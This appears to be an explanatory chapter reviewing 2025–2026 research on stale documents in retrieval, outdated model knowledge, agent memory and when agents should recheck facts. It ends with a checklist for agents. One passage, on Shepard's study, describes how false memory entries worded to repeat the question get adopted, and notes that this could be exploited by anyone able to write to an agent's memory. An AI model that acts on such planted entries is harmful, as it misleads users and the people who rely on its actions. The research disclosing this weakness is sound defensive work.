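Current reports about Maduro were easy to find once a system searched. For many other facts, both old and current pages are available. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how often a search returns the old ones. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with the current answer and the outdated one. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, of which they used 10,000 for testing. It also includes a search engine that holds both old and current versions of the articles.

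They ran the search engine with and without a rule that lowers the score of older documents. The table shows how often each kind of document appeared among the first five results:

| Ranking | Current document | Outdated document |
|---|---|---|
| By matching words | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| With a penalty for age | 70.2% | 49.5% |

Without the penalty, the search engine found outdated documents slightly more often than current ones. After the penalty was added, about half the searches still returned an outdated document, and the share of searches missing the current document from the first five results rose from 13% to 30%.

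Embedding models, which compare texts by meaning rather than shared words, had a similar problem. The best one tested put a current passage in the first five results for 73.1% of questions and an outdated one for 55.1%. Reordering the results with a second model raised both figures, to 77.5% and 56.8%. Two versions of an article may differ only in a name or a number, so a method that improves at finding one tends to find the other more often too. Ouyang and colleagues point out that old pages on the open web usually differ more from new ones, so these rates may not apply exactly there.

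The researchers then tested what an outdated passage does to the answer. Every prompt contained the current date, the date when each document was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. In one comparison, the models always got three passages, including a current one. The other two were either both irrelevant, or one irrelevant and one outdated:

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
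|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model responded that it didn't know. Even when they were given the right answer, the models gave three to five times as many wrong answers if one passage was outdated.

The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between models. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama 70B was right 90.1% of the time when the current passage came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen 7B did better with the current passage last, at 70.0% compared with 42.1% when it came first. A developer who changes the model should therefore test the order again.

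### When a stale document replaces a correct answer

The HoH results don't show how often the model would have been right without any documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured this directly in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. A stale document is a genuine one whose content was once true but no longer applies. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent on how far courts should defer to federal agencies.

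The model first answered each question without a document. The questions it answered correctly were then asked again with one stale document in the prompt. The poisoning rate, which involves no attacker despite its name, is the share of these second answers that were no longer correct.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. These are the results for medical questions:

| Document header | Instruction to follow the document | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
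|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with the year | no | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current", with the year | no | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral, with the year | yes | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current", with the year | yes | 66% | 76% |

The first row best shows what happens when a prompt simply includes a document, though its figures are approximate because they come from 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen. In the last two rows, the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Developers often add similar instructions to keep a model from making things up, and these results suggest that they should choose the wording carefully.

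With that instruction, poisoning rates for four open models ranged from 17% to 91% across the four subjects. Llama 70B had both the lowest rate, on software, and the highest, on medicine, so a larger model was not reliably safer.

In a stress test, GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%) after reading one stale document. Ahmed and colleagues report this alongside results for the prompt with the instruction but don't explicitly say which prompt GPT-5.5 received, so the 89% shouldn't be compared with the 30% and 37% from the neutral prompt. GPT-5.5 did better in the other subjects, losing 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

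The models also followed current documents. When the researchers replaced the stale medical document with an up-to-date version and kept the instruction, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. Without a document, they had got between 23 and 36 of those questions wrong. The models seemed to follow an old document for much the same reason as a new one.

### Dates and stated limits

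A model could in principle use a document's date to decide whether to trust it. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources gave a clear end date for the old guidance. They showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the current date in the prompt, so that the guidance still applied on one date but had been replaced by the other. Each time, the model chose between the old and new answers.

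Some versions of the prompt also included the date when the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The scores below are the share of old answers while the guidance was valid, minus the share afterwards. A model that always switched would score 1, and a model that ignored the date would score 0. None of these prompts included an instruction to follow the document.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
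|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Llama 70B switched correctly in 7 of the 50 cases when given only dates, in 47 when a sentence stated the end date, and in all 50 with a table. Dates alone don't show how long information stays valid, since a medical guideline from 2019 may still apply in 2026 or may have lasted six months. Once the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates.

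An experiment inside the larger models fits this explanation. The researchers copied the internal numbers at the current date from one prompt to its partner, much as van Adrichem and colleagues did with years and verbs. In Qwen 72B, this changed the gap between the two answers' scores by 23.08, almost exactly as much as changing the date did. Copying the numbers at the document's date changed the gap by 0.04. Some of the attention heads involved also helped the models decide whether an ordinary number was above a threshold. The experiment used only 20 cases per model, but it suggests that the models judge validity largely by comparing numbers.

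Asking the model whether a document is out of date is a poor substitute for stating the end date. Llama 8B labeled all 87 stale medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen 7B labeled 76 of the stale ones "uncertain". Both models also often answered incorrectly when given documents they had labeled as doubtful. In separate prompts that told the models to follow the document, Qwen got 36 of 49 questions wrong when it had labeled the document "uncertain", and Llama got 35 of 53 wrong when it had labeled the document superseded. Both models had answered these questions correctly without a document.

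### Ranking pages by date

Software can also try to remove stale documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results. It gives each document this score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{m + r}{2} + \frac{b}{10}$$

Here *m* measures how similar in meaning the document is to the question, and *r* runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The bonus *b* is 1 if the document contains explicit language about one piece of guidance replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

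The re-ranker was tested with Qwen 7B and GPT-4o on questions about medicine and law, using the prompt that told the model to follow the document. Each question had one current document and two stale ones. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but 53% to 61% of the answers were still poisoned. Without dates, three of the four results improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first.

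Preferring new documents is also wrong for questions about the past. In *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) first sort questions into current, historical and timeless. For a question about 2016, their system looks for documents within one year of that date and widens the window in steps, up to four years, until it finds one. A passage that gives someone's term in office as 2014 to 2018 counts as an exact match, because that period includes 2016.

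This careful window did little better than a fixed one of two years on either side. On 77 questions written from templates, the two methods differed by one correct answer. On 500 questions about Wikipedia articles, the system found a sentence containing the right answer 29.6% of the time, against 27.0% for the fixed window, a difference that could be due to chance. A method that simply lowered a document's score with each year of distance scored 23.4%. Most of the system's gains came from picking documents about the right person and then the right sentence in them.

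Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, instead train the search model itself to prefer text from a particular period, so it can work without a date on each document. They compared three versions on questions about 2018 and 2021, using a ranking score on a scale up to 100:

| Search model | Questions about 2018 | Questions about 2021 |
|---|---|---|
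| No preference for a period | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Trained to prefer 2018 | 38.7 | 11.6 |
| Trained to prefer 2021 | 23.2 | 42.9 |

Each trained version improved on its own year and got worse on the other year. The researchers can blend the parameters of two versions to cover the years between them, but the software still needs a way to determine which year a question is about.

A fixed penalty for age can't suit every kind of fact. For current questions, Agarwal and colleagues use a score that falls from 1 to 0 over ten years, so a page from last month scores 0.99 whether it contains a minister's name or an exchange rate. Fact duration prediction could set the penalty separately for each fact. Zhang and Choi tried this with answers from a 2018 and a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. They combined the answers, lowering their confidence in one if its copy was old compared with how long the fact was likely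 to last. They got 19.3% right, no better than the 19.6% from always using the newer copy. The method may help more with web pages that nobody maintains, but they didn't test those.

### One question, three pages

Suppose a user asks on 1 December 2026, "Who is the finance minister?" As in the earlier example, the previous minister resigned in February, and the government named her successor on 3 March. The search returns three pages:

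- **An old profile.** The ministry published it in March 2024, and it names the previous minister.
- **A news report.** It is dated 3 March 2026 and names the successor.
- **An undated aggregator page.** It is headed "Government ministers today" and still lists the previous minister, because its software copies an old list.

A system that uses the fetch date will treat the aggregator page as new. The similarity figures below are invented, and the next two columns use the re-ranker's formula without the bonus for replacement language:

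| Page | Similarity | Score with the fetch date for the aggregator | Score with no date for the aggregator | Applies on 1 December? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old profile | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | no |
| News report | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | yes, as far as the pages show |
| Aggregator page | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.39 | no |

Ranking by similarity puts the old profile first, while ranking with the fetch date puts the aggregator first. Both give the wrong minister, and the second result looks more trustworthy because the page seems to be from today. If the news report said that the new minister "replaces" the old one, the bonus would lift the report to 0.95 and into first place, but getting the right answer would then depend on that one word.

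Giving undated pages the lowest date score fixes this case but worsens results for some other queries. If the user had asked for the euro's exchange rate, the best source might be a live aggregator page with no publication date, and the rule would push it far down the ranking. The methods described earlier for dating a page can help, especially if they date each item on the page separately.

To rank pages by validity, the software has to compare them with one another. The profile can't show when the minister's term ended, because the ministry wrote it before she resigned. Since only one person holds the office at a time, the news report shows that her term had ended by 3 March 2026. The software can then mark the profile as valid from March 2024 until that date at the latest. The aggregator page gives the same name without a date, so it adds no evidence that she returned to office.

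This works only if the search finds the news report, and searches in the HoH tests often missed the current document. Without the report, the system would have two pages that name the same wrong minister. Their agreement is weak evidence if one may have copied the other, but a majority vote would make the error look more certain.

The news report is also nine months old. If finance ministers stay in office for three years on average, the lifetime formula from earlier gives a probability of $e^{-0.75/3}$, or about 78%, that the new minister still holds the post, so a second search for a later resignation would be worthwhile.

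### When the newest page is wrong

Recent dates most commonly mislead when they appear on old content, as on the aggregator page. A website may also change an article's date after fixing a typo, or republish a two-year-old report under today's date. Comparing the page with an earlier copy can reveal this. If the date has changed but the relevant sentence hasn't, the new date is no evidence that anyone checked the fact.

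A page can also be new and accurate but not apply yet. Suppose the government announces in November 2026 that a tax rate will rise from 20% to 22% on 1 January 2027. If someone asks on 1 December for the current rate, the older page correctly gives 20%, while the newest gives 22%. Ranking the pages by date gives the wrong answer even though both dates are right. The software also needs the date the new rate takes effect, which is usually in the text of the announcement.

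Developers can pass these limits to the model along with each passage, for example as "applies from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2026". When the end date is unknown, they should write that and add the date of the latest evidence, which for the news report could be "applies from 3 March 2026, end unknown, last confirmed 3 March 2026". These notes need to be accurate because the larger models, which switched almost perfectly when given correct end dates, may follow a wrong one just as closely and discard a page that still holds.

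## Checking facts again before an agent acts

A note such as "last confirmed 3 March 2026" shows how old evidence is when an agent finds it, but the agent may not use that evidence until much later. Suppose an agent planning a trip finds a hotel room for $180 at 09:00, compares flights, waits for the user's approval and books the room at 13:00. If the hotel raised its price at noon, the agent's figure is wrong by the time it books.

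An agent with a payment tool may pay without checking an outdated price that a user in a chat could look up first. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that pays a friend back for dinner. The agent uses a phone number to find the friend's payment account and stores the result. The number later passes to another contact, but the agent reuses the stored account without looking up the number again, and the money goes to the wrong person.

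An agent's beliefs can come from three places, and their ages run from different moments:

| Source | Age runs from | Usual age | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | the date of the text the model learned from | months to years | the name of a function in a software library |
| Stored memory | the session in which the agent wrote the note | days to months | a friend's payment account |
| Earlier tool result | the moment of the call | seconds to hours | a hotel price |

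Software can record the exact time of a tool call or a memory note. Beliefs from training usually have no date, so the model's cutoff gives only the latest date they could have. Calculating the age of any of these also requires the current date, so a model that gets the year wrong will get the ages wrong too.

### Outdated software knowledge

Code is useful for studying outdated beliefs from training because researchers can run it. When a library's developers rename a function or remove one of its options, a model may keep writing the old version.

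*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested language models with about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of three Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed, appeared or disappeared between versions than on unchanged ones. Adding the required version number to the prompt made no measurable difference. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Some of that gain probably came from clarifying which function the unfinished code needed.

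The models had no tools, so an agent that reads the documentation could do better. But Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If an old function still runs, the agent has no reason to check the documentation.

Supplying the new information doesn't always solve the problem. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to Python libraries since December 2023. They put a description of each change in the prompt and asked 11 older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, to write code that used it. About 75% of the programs adopted the change at least partly, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, 66% ran. Prompting the models to reason or review their own code raised the share by about 11 points. Outdated knowledge explains only some of the failures, since 16% of the programs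 that didn't adopt a change used the old interface. Another 42% left out the function.

A program that runs can still depend on a function that the library's developers plan to remove. In one test in *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), 30.5% of programs passed when such deprecated functions counted as correct, and 22.0% passed when they didn't. The 8.5% that passed only under the looser rule might break at the next upgrade. These benchmark results don't show how often deployed coding agents make such mistakes, but an agent can reduce the risk by checking which version is installed, reading the documentation for that version and treating deprecation warnings as errors.

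### Memories from earlier sessions

Ren and Zhang built a test called StaleWorld to measure what happens when stored memories go out of date. It has 787 tasks in simulated apps, such as paying someone or finding a user's most-played song. An agent based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model did each task in six separate sessions. After the third session, the researchers changed the data that the answer depended on, without telling the agent. In a control version, they changed nothing.

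They compared an agent without memory, one that reused its stored notes, and one that checked them first. For the third agent, software stored the facts behind each answer, such as who owned a phone number. Before reusing the answer, it looked up those facts again. If one had changed, the agent solved the task from scratch. These are the results for the last three sessions of the 700 tasks that the checks were designed for:

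| Agent | Success, data unchanged | Success, data changed | Cost per success, data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 219 |
| Memory without checks | 83.4% | 18.4% | 379 |
| Memory with checks | 80.7% | 70.6% | 163 |

The cost index counts 1 for each call to an app, 5 for each call to the model and 1 for every thousand tokens. Memory helped while the data stayed the same, but after a change, the agent that used its memory without checks did far worse than the one with no memory. Across all 787 tasks, it repeated the old answer in all 1,260 sessions where the answer had changed since it solved the question. It also acted on the wrong target, for example by paying the wrong person, in 143 of 849 sessions (16.8%), while the agent with checks did so once.

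A simpler policy is to discard every memory after a fixed time. In a smaller test with 49 tasks and changes at irregular times, agents that discarded memories after two, three or four sessions succeeded 80% to 82% of the time. An agent with live checks succeeded 91% of the time and cost about a third to a half less per success. The agent with live checks could also replay saved actions without calling the model, so the checks don't account for all of the saving.

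The main test favors checking, because the relevant data always changed halfway through and the researchers had written most of the checks by hand. On the other 87 tasks, where a model had to write the checks, the success rate after a change was 55.9%, hardly better than the 55.2% without memory, though the cost per success was 23% lower.

An agent can also check a fact before storing it. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a separate program that checks uncertain records against the live system, which it can read but not change. When a record goes out of date, *PACMI* (2026) recommends marking it invalid and keeping it as history. Without the mark, a search may keep returning the old record because it is still relevant to the question.

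### When a correction doesn't replace the old fact

A model may continue to act on old information even when newer information is available. *STALE* (2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which later evidence made a stored memory invalid. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and models often retrieved the update without acting on it.

In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) studied how the wording of a correction affects whether a model uses it. The experiments used precomputed memory, in which a model reads a text once and saves the resulting internal numbers for later questions. Each text had one outdated fact, and a separate sentence gave the correct one. Each question required combining two facts, and Shepard kept only questions that the model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered correctly from a corrected text and incorrectly from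 the outdated one.

With a single correction, the model answered about 34% of the questions correctly. When the correction was one of 512 updates, most of them about other facts, the figure fell to 9%. Selecting the most relevant updates beforehand raised it to 24%. A single correction worked about equally well as ordinary text or as part of the saved memory.

The wording of a correction mattered much more. The model used 93% of corrections that repeated the question they answered, but only 11% of those that gave a labeled value without saying what it was for. It also adopted 88% of false values that came with the question. Repeating the question therefore makes a model more likely to follow an update, whether or not the update is true. Anyone who can write to the agent's memory could exploit this.

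These percentages come mainly from one small model, invented texts and deliberately confusing wrong answers, so they don't show how often a current agent would ignore a correction. But they are a reason to replace an outdated record and rebuild any saved memory that contains it, because adding a correction alongside it may not be enough.

### Deciding whether to call a tool again

During a task, an agent has to judge whether an earlier tool result is still current enough to use. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compares models' decisions with people's. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, which range from archived records that rarely change to share prices that change within seconds. Each conversation ends with a question that the model could answer from an earlier tool result.

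The researchers made three copies of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. They scaled the gaps to the scenario, so a long gap for a share price was much shorter than one for an archive. At least five people then judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly.

The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which people clearly preferred one action. They report that people preferred a new tool call in 1,112 cases and a direct answer in 1,904, although the cut-offs they state would reverse the two groups. A model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted a call and how often it didn't when they wanted a direct answer. A model that always or never calls the tool scores 50%.

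The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps led most models to make more calls, whether or not people wanted one. Stating the elapsed time directly helped little.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even without timestamps, so they may have been using the number of messages as a rough measure of age. Six Qwen3 models rarely mentioned time in their written reasoning. Timestamps appeared in about 1% to 3% of it, and time-related words in 9% to 16%.

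A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Further training on people's preferred choices produced large gains, even on scenarios left out of the training. The researchers tried this training only on open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. The score also measures agreement with people who didn't bear the expense of a tool call or the consequences of a wrong answer. A reasonable person might accept a ten-minute-old hotel price in conversation but want a fresh one before paying.

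*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which the prompt contains the information needed to set a time limit. For example, the prompt might give a stored file's lifetime as one hour, and the model has to choose between reusing the file and refreshing it. The researchers fed the elapsed time directly into the internal layers of a 3-billion-parameter model and trained a small set of added parameters to use it.

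| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, no time | 37.3% |
| Untrained model, time in the prompt | 37.4% |
| Trained model, time fed to its internal layers | 93.1% |
| Trained model, time in the prompt | 98.9% |
| Fixed rules in ordinary code | 100% |

As in TicToc, training helped much more than supplying the time alone. But this test used one small model and artificial four-choice questions. The trained model with the internal channel scored only 50.7% on a type of time limit that had never appeared on its own in its training. When the researchers supplied the wrong elapsed time, it usually chose the action that fitted that time. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, and these results seem to support that.

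### Showing the current value

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which the researchers changed a value after an agent had read it but before the agent used it. For example, they changed the location of a clinic session before the agent booked an appointment, and a policy's payment limit before the agent approved an insurance claim. The agent could always return to the original page and see the new value.

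| Task and model | Nothing shown before acting | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic task, Opus followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with a reminder. In the insurance task, it looked up the policy again every time, even without a reminder. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may explain the difference.

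The samples were small and the workplace was simulated. After a correction for all the comparisons in the study, Sonnet's improvement is no longer statistically significant, but the benefit of showing Opus the new clinic location remains significant. The lesson for developers is to have software fetch the current value and show it when the agent makes a decision, because the agent may not act on a reminder to check.

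Rechecking matters even more for robots, because an object's position can change within seconds. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) describes simulated building tasks in which agents saw that bricks had moved but kept using the old positions. In one case, GPT-6 treated a shift of about 21 millimeters as minor settling and reused its earlier coordinates. These agents had already looked again, so another camera image alone might not have helped. The software also has to update the plan with the new position.

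### A rule for checking again

An agent can't check every fact before every step, so it needs a way to weigh the risk of skipping a check against the time and resources a check takes. Let *t* be the age of a belief and *m* the average lifetime of that kind of fact. Let *L* be the loss if the agent acts on an outdated value, and *c* the loss from checking, including any delay.

By the lifetime formula given earlier, the probability that the value has changed is $1-e^{-t/m}$. Acting without a check therefore loses $(1-e^{-t/m})L$ on average. If a check always returns the current value, it removes that loss and costs *c*. The agent should check when

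$$(1-e^{-t/m})L > c$$

Solving for the age at which the two sides are equal gives the break-even age:

$$t^* = -m\ln\left(1-\frac{c}{L}\right) \approx \frac{mc}{L}$$

The approximation works when checking is much less burdensome than a mistake. If checking is at least as burdensome as the mistake, it is never worthwhile.

Suppose hotel prices last 10 days on average, booking at an outdated price costs $40, and a check costs $0.02. The break-even age is 10 days × ($0.02 / $40), or about 7 minutes. The price in the opening example was four hours old when the agent booked. The chance that it had changed was about 1.7%, so the average loss was $0.66, or 33 times the cost of a check.

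A company's registered address might last 20 years on average. With the same loss and checking cost, the break-even age is about 3.7 days. It is short even for such a stable fact because the check costs only two cents. If the agent knows the address only from year-old training text, the average loss is about $1.95.

If the lifetime, loss and cost are the same for every fact, the rule is a fixed expiry time. Ren and Zhang found that fixed expiry times worked worse than live checks, but their agent had to solve the whole task again when a memory expired. A live check looks up only the few facts behind the answer, which makes *c* smaller and the break-even age shorter, so checking before every use can make sense.

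*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) uses a similar threshold for agents with a limited number of checks. The agent gives each belief a priority score and checks the highest-scoring belief if its score is above the threshold and the agent has checks left. Each check uses a step that could have gone towards the task.

### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that a check returns the value at the moment of action. In practice, the source may be out of date or the agent may wait before acting. If *r* is the age of the checked value when the agent finally uses it, the condition becomes

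$$(e^{-r/m}-e^{-t/m})L > c$$

Suppose the agent's hotel price is seven hours old, and it checks a travel site that copied the price six hours ago. The check lowers the average loss only from $1.15 to $0.99. It is still worth making, since it saves 16 cents and costs two, but most of the expected loss remains. The hotel's own booking system would be a much better source. A search can also make things worse if it returns a stale document and the agent abandons a correct belief because of it.

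Delay has the same effect. If the agent checks the price and then waits an hour for the user's approval, the average loss is back up to $0.17. The agent should therefore check the price after the user approves and, if it has changed, ask for approval again.

A fact can still change between the agent's last check and its action. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) defines a stale action as one that was valid when the agent generated it but became invalid before it ran because the screen changed. If a booking request includes the expected price, some services can reject the booking when the price no longer matches.

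Lifetimes are often guesses, and an average lifetime can be badly misleading. In the earlier mixture, half the values last a day and half last ten years, so the average is about five years. With the hotel's loss and checking cost, that average gives a break-even age of 22 hours. The correct break-even age is about 1.4 minutes, because the values that last a day cause nearly all the early changes. When an agent can't tell which kind of value it has, it should assume a short lifetime. If it knows when a value is scheduled to change, such as new prices at midnight, it should use that schedule instead of the formula.

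Irreversible acts are a problem for the rule because it treats a loss as an amount that averages out over many decisions. That may be reasonable for $40 hotel mistakes, but not for a deleted archive or a company's only payroll transfer. Before acts like these, the agent should always check the facts again, however recent they are, and get the user's confirmation. Confirmation alone isn't enough, since the user may be relying on the same outdated value.

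Some answers depend on so many facts that checking them all takes no less work than starting again. In a simulation by Ren and Zhang, checking an answer that depended on one fact took about half as much work as solving the problem again, but checking an answer that combined many facts took just as much.

### A checklist for agents

1. **Read the clock.** Get the date, time and time zone from the system at the start of the task and again before each action. Have ordinary code calculate ages and break-even times.
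2. **Mark each belief with its source and date.** A note might read "$180, hotel booking system, 1 December 2026, 09:00 UTC". For a fact from training, write "from training, no later than June 2026", using the model's own cutoff.
3. **Check again before writing or paying.** Do this before sending a message, changing a record or deleting a file, too. For steps that only read or compare information, use the break-even age to decide.
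4. **Use the source that controls the fact.** For a price, this is the seller's system. For a software function, it is the installed version and its documentation.
5. **Show the model the current value next to the old one.** If they differ, replace the old value in the plan and in stored memory. Ask the user again if the change affects something they approved.
6. **Act at once, then confirm the result.** Include the expected value in the request if the service can reject a mismatch. Afterwards, read the booking or record back from the system.
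7. **Log what the agent relied on.** Record the value, its source, the time of the check and the time of the action. Also record the text or image that the model received, because a server's log can show that it sent a page but not that the page reached the model.
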